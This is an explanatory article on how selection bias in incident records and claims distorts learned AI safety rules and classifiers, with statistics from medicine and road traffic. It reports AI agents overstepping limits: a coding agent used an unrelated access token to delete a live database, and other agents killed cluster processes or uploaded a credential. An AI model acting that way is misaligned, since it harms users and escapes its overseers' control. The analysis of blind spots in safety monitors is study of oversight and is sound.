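# Selection bias in safety rules learned from recorded incidents and insurance claims

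## How a record of past harm becomes a safety rule

Developers of AI systems rely on automatic checks, including safety rules and safety classifiers, to stop harmful behaviour. A safety rule is an explicit condition under which a system blocks or flags an action, such as a ban on deleting cloud storage in bulk. A safety classifier is a trained model that scores an input, output or action as safe or unsafe. Developers can base either one on their own idea of what might go wrong or on records of what has gone wrong, such as incident reports, user complaints, logs of AI agents' actions and insurance claims. These records are incomplete because a harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it to the system and reports it, which is more likely for some harms than others. Selection bias is the error that results when the recorded cases differ systematically from all cases.

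In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using an AI coding agent, a language model that can search files, run commands and call outside services for a user. The agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Car rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the event on X, and within the week Railway had changed its product. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway,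 explains that deletions sent through the programming interface used to take effect at once, while dashboard users had 48 hours to undo one. The 48-hour delay now covers both, so a single event that its victim noticed and published led to a rule for every deletion.

Suppose that in the same week the agent had also copied a customer list to a server that outsiders can read, overwritten a folder of old contracts that nobody will open before the next audit, and changed a rounding step so that some renters paid slightly too much. None of these actions would cause an immediate, visible failure. The renters may never check their bills, and whoever opens the folder a year later will have little reason to suspect an agent. Railway's delay would not prevent any of the three. A classifier trained on the week's log would have the database deletion as its only example of harm and the other three actions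 as examples of ordinary work.

### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm. The PocketOS deletion was an incident even though Railway later recovered the data, because PocketOS and its customers had to work without it in the meantime. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because someone or something caught it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. An agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

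The line between an incident and a near miss is not sharp. In November 2026 an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which were later recovered from Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Whether that is an incident or a near miss depends on whether the lost time counts as harm. Official usage also varies. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or death, and an "incident" substantially raises the risk of an accident. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. In the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, "incident" covers both harm and near harm,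 according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Counts from different records may therefore cover different kinds of event.

A claim is a demand that an insurer or a party held liable pay for a loss. The post on X was only a report, but Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel, and a demand that Railway pay for the lost business would be a claim.

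Ground truth means the labels that a learning method treats as correct. These labels are usually somebody's judgement, so they can be wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a log that the company keeps of its agents' misbehaviour, with entries such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's authentication token to a computing cluster. Anthropic used such cases to design a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run, with more than twenty default rules on what to block. To test the classifier on real behaviour, the company used 52 actions labelled dangerous as its ground truth, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it.

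Recall is the share of dangerous actions that a rule or classifier catches, and precision is the share of the actions it blocks that were dangerous. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 dangerous actions, a recall of 83%, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work. Precision also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If ten actions in every 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier with those rates would catch about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 others, so only one block in six would be justified. The recall figure covers only dangerous actions that had been noticed, and Anthropic had tuned part of the classifier on the same 52. Its recall on dangerous actions that escaped notice is unknown.

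### From event to label

A harm becomes training data for a classifier through seven steps: occurrence, detection, attribution to the system, reporting or filing, entry in a database, labelling and training. Different people make the decisions at each step, mostly without a training set in mind.

Which harms occur depends on who deploys a system, what they use it for, and which safeguards are in place. An action that a safeguard blocks causes no harm, and it is recorded as a near miss only if someone logs the block.

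Users have the first chance to catch a dangerous action, but they often aren't paying attention. People approve 97% of the permission prompts that Anthropic's coding agent shows them. To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was using the study to argue for its automatic check. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so people protecting their own work may do better. Some of the damage would also be discovered later. But if a log uses refusals to identify dangerous actions, it misses the ones that users approve.

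The victim, an engineer or an outside investigator must then connect the harm to the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the evidence this requires, including the prompts, the model's reasoning traces and its calls to outside tools. Developers hold most of that material, but they don't keep it for long. Anthropic's default at the time was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days. If a harm is discovered after the logs are deleted, people may attribute it to human error or an unexplained fault.

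The person harmed or the company responsible decides whether to report a harm, and their interests differ. Crane wanted publicity, but a company may want to avoid it because plaintiffs can obtain a written account of harm through legal discovery, the procedure by which parties to a lawsuit get each other's documents. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, observes that many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". The policyholder decides whether to file an insurance claim. If nobody reports a harm, the only record of it is in a private file or the victim's memory.

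Editors then decide which reports enter the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate records of events involving AI agents and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. It quarantined another 52 leads for which no supporting source could be retrieved and excluded them from its statistics. Requiring a source keeps out rumours, but it also excludes real harms whose victims left no public document.

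Annotators, or increasingly language models, then describe each case in the categories that a learning method needs. The OECD's public monitor has an entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), with a machine-written summary. The summary still lists "significant data loss" as a consequence, although Railway restored the data, and the entry places the case under real estate, although PocketOS serves car rental firms. Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on definitions and examples reduced the variation between human annotators but did not eliminate it. A record with no usable label stays in the database but is not used for training.

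At the last step, a developer assembles the training set. A classifier needs examples of both safe and harmful behaviour, but a record of harm supplies only the harmful ones. The convenient source of safe examples is everything else in the log, so a harm that dropped out at any earlier step but left a trace in the log is usually labelled safe. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of this mistake, "missing data treated as absence of harm", among the problems with raw incident counts. An analyst counting incidents can limit the damage by presenting the total as a lower bound, as the paper does. Training has no such caveat, and each harm labelled safe pushes the classifier towards allowing similar ones. The deleted database and the copied customer list differ in their recording propensity, which is the probability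 that a harm that occurred enters the record, given its features.

### Omissions, false entries and wrong causes

Leaving harms out of the record mainly lowers a classifier's recall, the share of harmful actions it catches. The loss is uneven because unnoticed harms tend to have features in common. If quiet data leaks rarely reach the record, the classifier will be weak at detecting them, even if it was trained on many deletions.

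The record can also contain events that harmed nobody. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data. A paper on the flaw used the phrase "real-world exploit" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer and coded the event as a demonstration. Only 184 of their 487 records involve harm to a real party. Demonstrations and near misses can still justify a rule, since a proven weakness is worth fixing. But if a developer treats all 487 records as harms and trains a classifier on them to recognize harmful actions, it may also block harmless ones, which would lower its precision.

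A wrong cause is harder to spot because the event and the harm are both real. In the OECD's entry on PocketOS, the cause is the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems, in which a single call could wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume, and the tokens carried broad permissions. Abdelwahab also pointed to the token, which gave access to the whole account, and to an old API route. When Crane asked the agent, it produced an apology for guessing instead of verifying. Live Science cautions against reading that apology as an account by something that understood what it had done.

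Depending on the diagnosis, the rule might require confirmation before a deletion, limit what the tokens permit, or forbid agents to use credentials that nobody gave them. Railway's delay would have saved this database whichever diagnosis is right. But it would not stop an agent from using a stray token to read private data or send it elsewhere, and if the token was the main cause, the next incident is more likely to be of that kind. Such disputes are common. Kumar and colleagues marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Ezell and colleagues recommend treating an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which a training label cannot represent if it allows only one cause.

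### Why developers use such records anyway

The alternative is for developers to imagine the failures themselves, but they will miss some. McGregor's founding argument for the AI Incident Database was that even well-intentioned developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once a system is in use. Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence for this by comparing their registry with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 constructed tests for AI agents. Every test begins with an attacker, and together they cover three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, the parts of a system through which a failure can enter. The registry also holds 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which did real harm. InjecAgent was designed to test attacks, so this gap is not a flaw in it, but a developer who relied on it alone would never test for a case like PocketOS.

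Anthropic's classifier also did worse on real cases than on synthetic ones. It missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. The comparison is rough because the real set is small and the two sets contain different kinds of behaviour. Still, a developer who ran only the synthetic tests would have overestimated the classifier.

Records also document consequences that somebody suffered, so a developer doesn't have to guess whether an action matters. They are easy to collect, since complaints, bug reports and logs accumulate in the normal course of business. The AI Incident Database began with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. Labelled examples of one specific danger are harder to get. Anthropic had only 52, because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone must then capture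 and label it.

Aviation is the model for turning records of past harm into safety rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and stores its findings in a searchable database, with details such as the weather, the aircraft and the phase of flight. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants and mechanics, and held over a million when Turri and Dzombak (2022) described it. McGregor drew direct inspiration from the accident database and a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He credits that fall to decades of improvement in safety systems and training, to which the study of past accidents contributed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the records.

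The precedent supports learning from reported events, but not drawing conclusions about unreported ones. NASA warns that its reports cannot show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. An investigator can learn from one cockpit fire without assuming anything about the flights that produced no report. But training a classifier to distinguish recorded harms from all other activity requires assuming that the unreported cases were safe.

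## What unrecorded harm does to a learned classifier

To see what follows when some of the unrecorded cases were harmful, let x stand for the features of an action, meaning whatever the developer's log holds about it, such as the command and the files it touched. Y is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it did not. S is 1 if the record lists the action as harmful and 0 otherwise. The recording propensity is

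e(x) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x),

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose for now that there are no false reports. An action then appears in the record only if it did harm and the harm also passed every step on the way in, so the two probabilities multiply:

P(S = 1 | x) = e(x) × P(Y = 1 | x).

The developer wants the last factor, the true probability of harm, but a classifier trained on the record estimates the product. Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* that such a classifier approaches the best predictor of S as it gets more training examples, and that this is generally not the best predictor of Y. A low score can mean that an action rarely causes harm, or that people rarely notice and report the harm it causes.

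Machine-learning researchers call this problem positive-unlabeled learning. Some cases are known to be positive, and the rest are an unlabeled mix of positives and negatives. Medical records are a common example, since a patient with no recorded diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of social networks, where moderators mark only some of the unlawful posts. The simplest approach, called the naive method, counts every unmarked case as negative. It underestimates the probability of the positive class, and the error grows as the marked share of the positives shrinks.

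### When the ranking survives and when it reverses

How much damage this does depends on whether e(x) varies. In the mildest case, e(x) is the same number, c, for every harm. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto formalised this assumption in 2008, and it is known as "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Under SCAR, the recorded harms are a random sample of all harms, and every score is c times what it should be.

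If each harm has a 30% chance of being recorded (c = 0.3), an action with a 90% chance of harm gets a score of 0.27, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.15. The scores are all too low by the same factor, so they still rank the actions correctly. A developer who flags everything above 0.5 will flag nothing, because no score can exceed 0.3. Dividing the scores by c, or lowering the threshold to 0.15, fully corrects this.

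SCAR makes the mathematics easy, and most methods rely on it. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) says that it seldom holds in practice, and gives the example of security blocklists, which tend to contain the widely known types of malicious activity. The weaker assumption is "selected at random", or SAR, under which a harm's chance of entering the record may depend on its features but on nothing else. The name is misleading, since selection under SAR can be very uneven. For instance, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the severity of their symptoms and on their social and economic position.

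*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes that even SAR fails when recording depends on variables missing from the data. For example, whether an overcharge comes to light may depend on whether the customer has an accountant who checks invoices, which no agent log contains.

Under SAR the order of the scores can be wrong too. Let A and B be two kinds of action with true harm rates r_A and r_B, and suppose that B is the more dangerous, so r_B is larger than r_A. Their recorded rates are e_A × r_A and e_B × r_B. A looks worse than B whenever the first product exceeds the second, and dividing both sides by e_B × r_A gives the condition for a reversal:

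e_A / e_B > r_B / r_A.

The ranking reverses when A's advantage in getting into the record is larger than B's lead in doing harm.

Suppose behaviour A is easy to notice, such as deleting live data, and behaviour B is hard to notice, such as copying customer data to a place where outsiders can read it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | A (conspicuous) | B (quiet) |
|---|---|---|
| Times the behaviour occurs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
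| True harms | 100 | 500 |
| True harm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Recording propensity | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Recorded harms | 60 | 20 |
| Recorded harm rate | 0.6% | 0.2% |

B is five times as dangerous as A, but harm from A is 15 times as likely to be recorded, so A looks three times as dangerous as B.

A 15-fold gap in how often two kinds of harm are recorded can build up from modest differences, because a harm has to pass several steps to reach the record. If a harm of kind A has a 0.88 probability of getting through each of four steps (detection, attribution, reporting and entry), about 60% of such harms are recorded. If a harm of kind B is about half as likely to get through each step, with a probability of 0.45, about 4% are recorded.

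In crime statistics, the chance that an incident is recorded can differ between groups at more than one step. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes a person's report to the police from the police's decision to record a crime. It cites research on Kensington, where middle-class complaints tended to pass both steps. The police tended to reject reports from the white working class, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. The paper merges the two steps into a single reporting rate because separate figures are almost impossible to get from a local police force. A single rate is enough to correct a total, but anyone trying to raise the rate would need to know at which step cases are lost.

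A naive classifier can still make the right decisions if propensities are high enough. Coudray and colleagues cite a condition for classifiers that flag an action when it is more likely than not to be harmful. For every action that deserves a flag, the propensity e(x) must be at least 1 / (2 × P(Y = 1 | x)). An action that is certain to do harm needs a propensity of at least 0.5, and one with a 60% chance of doing harm needs at least about 0.83. They consider this restrictive because the cases hardest to classify tend to be the ones people rarely label.

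Harm from any one kind of action is usually rarer than that, so a developer would pick a lower threshold, t. By the same reasoning, the classifier then flags x only if e(x) is at least t / P(Y = 1 | x). Suppose the aim is to flag every behaviour that does harm at least once in 200 uses, as both A and B do. A needs a propensity of at least 0.5 and has 0.6, so the classifier flags it. B needs only 0.1 because it does harm five times as often, but its propensity is 0.04, so the classifier does not flag it.

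### Why a test on the same record hides the error

A developer would normally test a rule on cases held out from training before using it. A rule that flags A and allows B catches 60 of the 80 recorded harms, a recall of 75%, but only 100 of the 600 harms that occurred, or 16.7%. A rule that flagged only B would have a recall of 25% on recorded harms and 83.3% on all harms. A developer who compared the two rules using only recorded harms would reject the one that catches more harms overall.

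Testing the rule on a held-out random fifth of the log would not reveal the problem. That fifth would contain about 12 recorded harms of kind A and four of kind B, and the first rule would again catch 75% of them. The harms of kind B that people failed to notice are labeled as safe actions in both the training and test data, so the test counts the rule as correct when it allows them.

The ratio of caught to missed harms in the record equals the true ratio multiplied by the propensity of the caught harms and divided by that of the missed ones. Here the true ratio is 100 to 500, or 0.2. The caught harms' propensity is 15 times that of the missed ones, so the recorded ratio is 3, or 60 to 20. If both groups have the same propensity, as under SCAR, the two ratios are equal and a held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of recall.

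The same relation applies to the 83% recall of Anthropic's classifier, which caught about 43 known dangerous actions and missed nine. If the actions it catches are twice as likely to be noticed as those it misses, the nine misses should count as 18, and true recall is about 70%. If they are ten times as likely, true recall is about 32%. The real factor is unknown and could be below 1, which would put true recall above 83%.

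Precision, by contrast, looks lower than it is. According to the record, a rule that blocks behaviour B, whose harm mostly goes unrecorded, is justified once in 500 blocks, when the true figure is once in 20. To a developer weighing safety against the annoyance of needless blocks, blocking B therefore seems to annoy users for too little benefit.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by measuring the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, studied how to choose between classifiers when the test data, like the training data, contain only known positives and unlabeled cases. They proved that if every positive is equally likely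 to be labeled, the classifier with the higher expected AUC on such data also has the higher true AUC. The guarantee depends on that condition. In the example, a classifier that scores A above B has an AUC of about 0.63 on the recorded data, but its true AUC is 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the developer more confident in a wrong estimate. If the log grows a hundredfold and the propensities stay the same, it will hold 6,000 harms of kind A and 2,000 of kind B. The first rule's estimated recall will still be about 75%, more than four times the true figure, but its margin of error will shrink from about ten percentage points to about one.

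### One recorded rate, many explanations

In general, no method can recover e(x) from the record, because the developer observes only the product of two unknowns, the rate of harm and the share of harms recorded. B's recorded rate of 0.2% is equally consistent with a behaviour that does harm 5% of the time and has 4% of its harms recorded, one that does harm 0.2% of the time and has every harm recorded, and one that does harm half the time and has one harm in 250 recorded.

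Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, give the extreme case. A propensity of 1 everywhere, meaning that every harmful case is recorded, and a classifier that predicts the record together explain the observed data perfectly but are still wrong. A developer who treats unrecorded cases as safe accepts both, and a good fit to the data is no evidence that they are right.

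Assuming a shape for the harm and recording functions helps only partly. Furmańczyk and colleagues studied what happens when both follow a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the features. They proved that the recorded rates then determine the two curves, but not which curve is which. For behaviour A, swapping them would turn a 1% harm rate and a 60% chance of recording into a 60% harm rate and a 1% chance of recording, which would justify a very different rule. To tell the curves apart, the researchers assume that the harm curve has the larger coefficients overall, which cannot be checked from the records.

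Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, assume instead that recording depends on only some of the features and that the developer knows which. Cases that agree on those features all have the same propensity, so within each such group the problem reduces to SCAR. SCAR alone is not enough to determine c, so each group also needs further information, such as a set of cases that are certain to be positive. Bekker and Davis give the example of sorting web pages into commercial and other pages, where any page with a "buy" button is commercial, whatever led someone to label it. For a quiet harm, the developer would need to know in advance of a kind of quiet action that is always harmful.

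The alternative is to use information from outside the record. Kato, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data*, consider advertisers and online services that learn what people like from their clicks. A person who did not click on an item may have disliked it or never seen it. Dividing the click rate by the viewing rate gives the true rate of liking, provided that separate data show which kinds of item people saw and that being shown an item is unrelated to liking it once its features are taken into account.

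The equivalent for an AI agent would be a log of which actions someone examined. If reviewers had examined 4% of B's actions, chosen without regard to harm, and recognised every harm they saw, the 20 recorded harms would imply 500 in total. But people mostly examine an action because something about it already looks wrong, so dividing the recorded harms by the share examined would overstate the total.

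### Harms that never reach the record

Where e(x) is zero, the recorded rate is zero whatever the true rate. If the example also included a behaviour C that occurred 10,000 times and did harm 2,000 times, with none of the harm recorded, a classifier trained on the record would rank C as the safest of the three. The rounding error that slightly overcharges customers could be such a behaviour. The rule that flags only A would still have a recall of 75% on the record, but its true recall would fall from 16.7% to 3.8%.

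Correction methods that reweight recorded harms cannot help here, because no harm of kind C was recorded. Kumagai and colleagues therefore assume, as earlier work does, that practically every kind of positive has a propensity above zero. Coudray and colleagues proved an error guarantee for a classifier trained with known propensities, but it has the same limitation because it depends on the number of cases multiplied by the smallest propensity. If the smallest propensity is 0.04, a developer needs roughly 25 times as many cases for the same guarantee as with a complete record, and the number needed grows without bound as the smallest propensity approaches zero.

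In a finite record, a very small chance of being recorded is hard to tell from zero. If 500 harms each have a 0.0004 chance of being recorded, there is about an 82% chance that none of them appears. A behaviour with no recorded harms could therefore be harmless, or it could have caused harm hundreds of times.

### What experiments with hidden labels found

To measure the damage, researchers take data whose true labels they know, hide some of the positive labels, and compare what different methods learn. If the propensities are known, each recorded positive can stand for 1/e(x) positives, so A's 60 recorded harms count as 100 and B's 20 count as 500. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis proved that an error measure built on these weights is correct on average. They also found that errors in the propensities matter only for true positives. In the example, a developer who put B's propensity at 0.2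 would estimate 100 harms instead of 500 and conclude that B was as dangerous as A.

The researchers used eight datasets, covering text, images and tables, and added four artificial yes-or-no features to each. These features determined each positive's chance of keeping its label, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers compared five approaches, all built on logistic regression. One was trained on all the true labels, another was the naive method, and two assumed SCAR and estimated the share of positives. The fifth was their own method, which estimates the harm curve and the propensity curve in turn until both settle. It was given the features that governed the labelling.

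Bekker and colleagues' method ranked significantly better on AUC than the naive method and both SCAR methods. Its propensity estimates were also close to the true values on every dataset except one about mushrooms. More surprisingly, the naive method sometimes beat the SCAR methods. Bekker and colleagues attribute this to the fact that SCAR methods are designed to flag the right number of cases. If a SCAR method assigns the missing positives to the wrong cases, it flags harmless cases and still misses harmful ones, whereas the naive method only misses harmful ones. A developer who knows that 600 harms occurred and scales up the recorded pattern to match would make the same mistake by blocking many more actions of kind A.

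These experiments were easier for the learner than a real record of harm would be. The researchers hid the labels themselves and specified which features mattered to their method. The propensities they used also differed by a factor of four at most, so the records could reverse the order of two groups only if the groups' true rates differed by less than that.

In their earlier paper, Bekker and Davis measured how much wrongly assuming SCAR worsens a classifier's results. They built 12 tasks from newsgroup posts, such as telling posts about science from posts about recreation, and made a positive post's chance of keeping its label depend on which of three common words it contained. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the 12 tasks, a classifier with all the true labels scored 0.74, one that modelled the uneven labelling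 scored 0.69, and one that assumed SCAR scored 0.60. In a second set of tests, where labelling depended on one word, results under SCAR got worse as that word's effect on labelling grew.

Kumagai and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026. Only 10% of the positives kept their labels, and some kinds of positive were more likely to keep them than others. On a set of small photographs, the naive method had an average AUC of 0.80. A well-known SCAR method had 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Another method that also assumes SCAR, but trains directly for a high AUC, had 0.86. On a diabetes dataset, the naive method had 0.74 and did as well as anything else they tried, including their own method, which uses extra information about how certain each label is. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the assumption behind it, so a developer cannot tell from the assumption alone how much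 damage to expect. All of these comparisons also used test data with true labels, which a developer with only an incident record does not have.

### Adding false reports

Real records do contain false reports. Let f(x) be the probability that a harmless action with features x enters the record as harmful. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

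P(S = 1 | x) = e(x) × P(Y = 1 | x) + f(x) × P(Y = 0 | x).

Because most actions are harmless, even a tiny f(x) adds many entries. If one harmless action in 200 leads to a false report, A gains about 50 entries and B about 48. The record then holds 110 entries for A and 68 for B, so A looks 1.6 times as dangerous as B instead of three times. The gap is narrower, but the labels are less accurate. About 45% of the entries for A and 70% of those for B are now false, so a classifier would learn what a harmful B looks like mainly from harmless examples.

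False reports may also be more common for conspicuous behaviour, since people can only complain about what they see. If 1 in 100 harmless cases of A draws a false report and no harmless case of B does, the record contains 159 cases of A and 20 of B, so A looks about eight times as dangerous.

If e and f are each constant across actions, the recorded rate is f plus (e − f) times the true rate. It rises with the true rate as long as e is larger than f, so the ranking survives, as it does under SCAR. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers trained to maximise AUC, but cautions that wrong labels still hurt when data are limited. Menon and colleagues require e(x) to exceed f(x) for every kind of action, so that a harmful action is always more likely to be recorded than a harmless one. Quiet harms can easily fail this condition because their e is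 small. B's propensity is 0.04, so if 4% of harmless B actions were also reported, B's recorded rate would be 4% however dangerous it was.

Menon and colleagues also proved that a ranking can stay correct when error rates vary from case to case, if two conditions hold. Mistakes must be most common where the true answer is most uncertain, and the rate of missed harms minus the rate of false reports must not rise as harm becomes more likely. They consider these conditions reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. The example fails the second condition even without false reports, because the share of harms missed rises from 40% for A to 96% for B, the more dangerous behaviour.

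## How many harms and near misses go unreported in medicine, aviation and road traffic

The example of behaviours A and B used invented recording propensities of 0.6 and 0.04. To measure a real propensity, researchers have to search the same cases again, more thoroughly, and count the harms that the record missed. A reporting system's own totals are not enough, because a rise in reports may mean more harm or more willingness to report it. Hospitals are a good place for a second search because staff write up every patient's stay, whether or not anything goes wrong, and a reviewer can go back to the chart years later.

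### Hospital reports compared with patient records

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 patient records from 2004 with four reporting systems in 14 Dutch hospitals. An adverse event is an unintended injury that results from care rather than from the illness and leads to a longer stay, disability or death. Nurses screened the records for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room. If a record contained one, two physicians independently judged whether care had injured the patient. The reviewers found 498 adverse events in 441 patients.

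The researchers then looked for those events in the hospitals' staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. They first matched 422 reports to 348 of the patients by identity. They then compared the descriptions, counting a report as a match even if it described only an earlier event that had led to the injury. Only 18 of the 498 adverse events (3.6%) appeared in any of the four systems.

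The sensitivity of the reports (the medical term for recall) was also 3.6% when counted by patient, because 16 of the 441 injured patients had a report about their injury. The positive predictive value, or precision, was 4.6%, because those 16 were among 348 patients with a report. Most reports concerned something else, such as the way a doctor had spoken to the family. Even so, 62 of the 348 patients with a report on any subject (18%) had suffered an adverse event, compared with 8.2% of all patients. The rate among patients without a report was 7.5%, so the absence of a report was very weak evidence that a patient had not been injured.

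Staff had reported ten of the events and patients or their relatives nine, with only one event reported by both groups. Capture-recapture methods use overlaps like this to estimate how many cases are on neither list. Staff wrote far more reports, 353 against 69 among the matched patients, but only 3% of theirs described an adverse event that the reviewers had found, compared with 16% of the patients' reports. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues suggest that this is because nurses write most staff reports and mainly report on nursing, while adverse events often arise from doctors' treatment. The events that staff reported were also rated more preventable, averaging 4.6 on a six-point scale against 2.4 for those that patients reported, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample.

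The 3.6% is probably somewhat too low. Some complaints and claims about 2004 will have arrived after the year ended, and doctors often discuss complications in internal meetings that leave no formal record. The researchers had to set aside 1,236 of the hospitals' 10,668 reports, some because they were anonymous or named no patient. If those had matched at the same rate as the rest, the share would still be only about 4%. Roughly half of the sampled records belonged to patients who had died, so the figure may not hold for ordinary admissions.

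### How trigger tools find events that nobody reported

Patient-safety researchers call the 18 warning signs in the Dutch study triggers. A trigger is a chart entry that often follows an injury, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. For example, if a patient on a strong painkiller receives the drug that reverses it, someone may have given too much of the painkiller. These entries are in the chart even if nobody thinks of the episode as an error, so reviewers can find them without relying on anyone to report it.

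The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, developed the best-known version, the Global Trigger Tool, in 2003 as a cheaper alternative to reading whole charts. Nurses or pharmacists look for triggers and, if they find one, read further to see whether care harmed the patient. A physician then confirms or rejects the finding. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) describes an Estonian version in which nurses have at most 20 minutes per record.

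Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals*, tried the tool on 795 admissions to three large American hospitals, all with well-established safety programmes. They compared it with the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems and with the Patient Safety Indicators, a government method that automatically searches discharge codes. The three methods together found 393 adverse events. The trigger tool found 354, the discharge codes 35, and voluntary reporting four.

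The paper's best-known result is that the usual methods, voluntary reports and discharge codes, together missed 90% of adverse events. Voluntary reporting alone missed 99%. At one hospital, a local team also reviewed everything on file about the same patients, including their earlier health records. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, and voluntary reporting identified none.

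The tool is imperfect. The counts for the three methods add up to 393, so either no event turned up twice or the paper credited each event to a single method. If there was no overlap, the tool missed all four of the events that staff had reported, and four of the eight deaths. The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and Classen and colleagues all had ties to it. Kannukene and colleagues cite a systematic review in which pairs of reviewers agreed on 83–94% of their judgements, but also a study in which the results of repeat reviews matched poorly. A thorough search therefore has its own recording propensity, and any harm that both the search and the reporting system miss makes the reporting system look better than it is.

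Other comparisons also give low figures, though they vary. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited by Kannukene and colleagues, found that voluntary reporting captured about 4% of the adverse events found by trigger-based reviews. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues cite a British hospital whose reporting system picked up 5% of harmful incidents. The inspector general of the US health department, whose staff review the charts of older patients on Medicare, has found higher shares. In a 2012 report, hospitals' incident systems had captured 14% of harmful events, and in a July 2025 report, hospitals had captured about half. Part of the spread arises because the studies define harm and capture differently, but it is still too wide to apply a single figure to another kind of record.

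### Crashes that never reach the police

Most road-safety research relies on police reports. To find out which crashes these miss, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) paid for a telephone survey of 32,734 people in 2009 and 2010. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) covers the 2,299 crashes that respondents described from the previous 12 months. After weighting the answers to match the population, the researchers estimated that 29.3% of crashes had not been reported to the police, including 35.6% of those that only damaged vehicles and 15.4% of those that injured the respondent.

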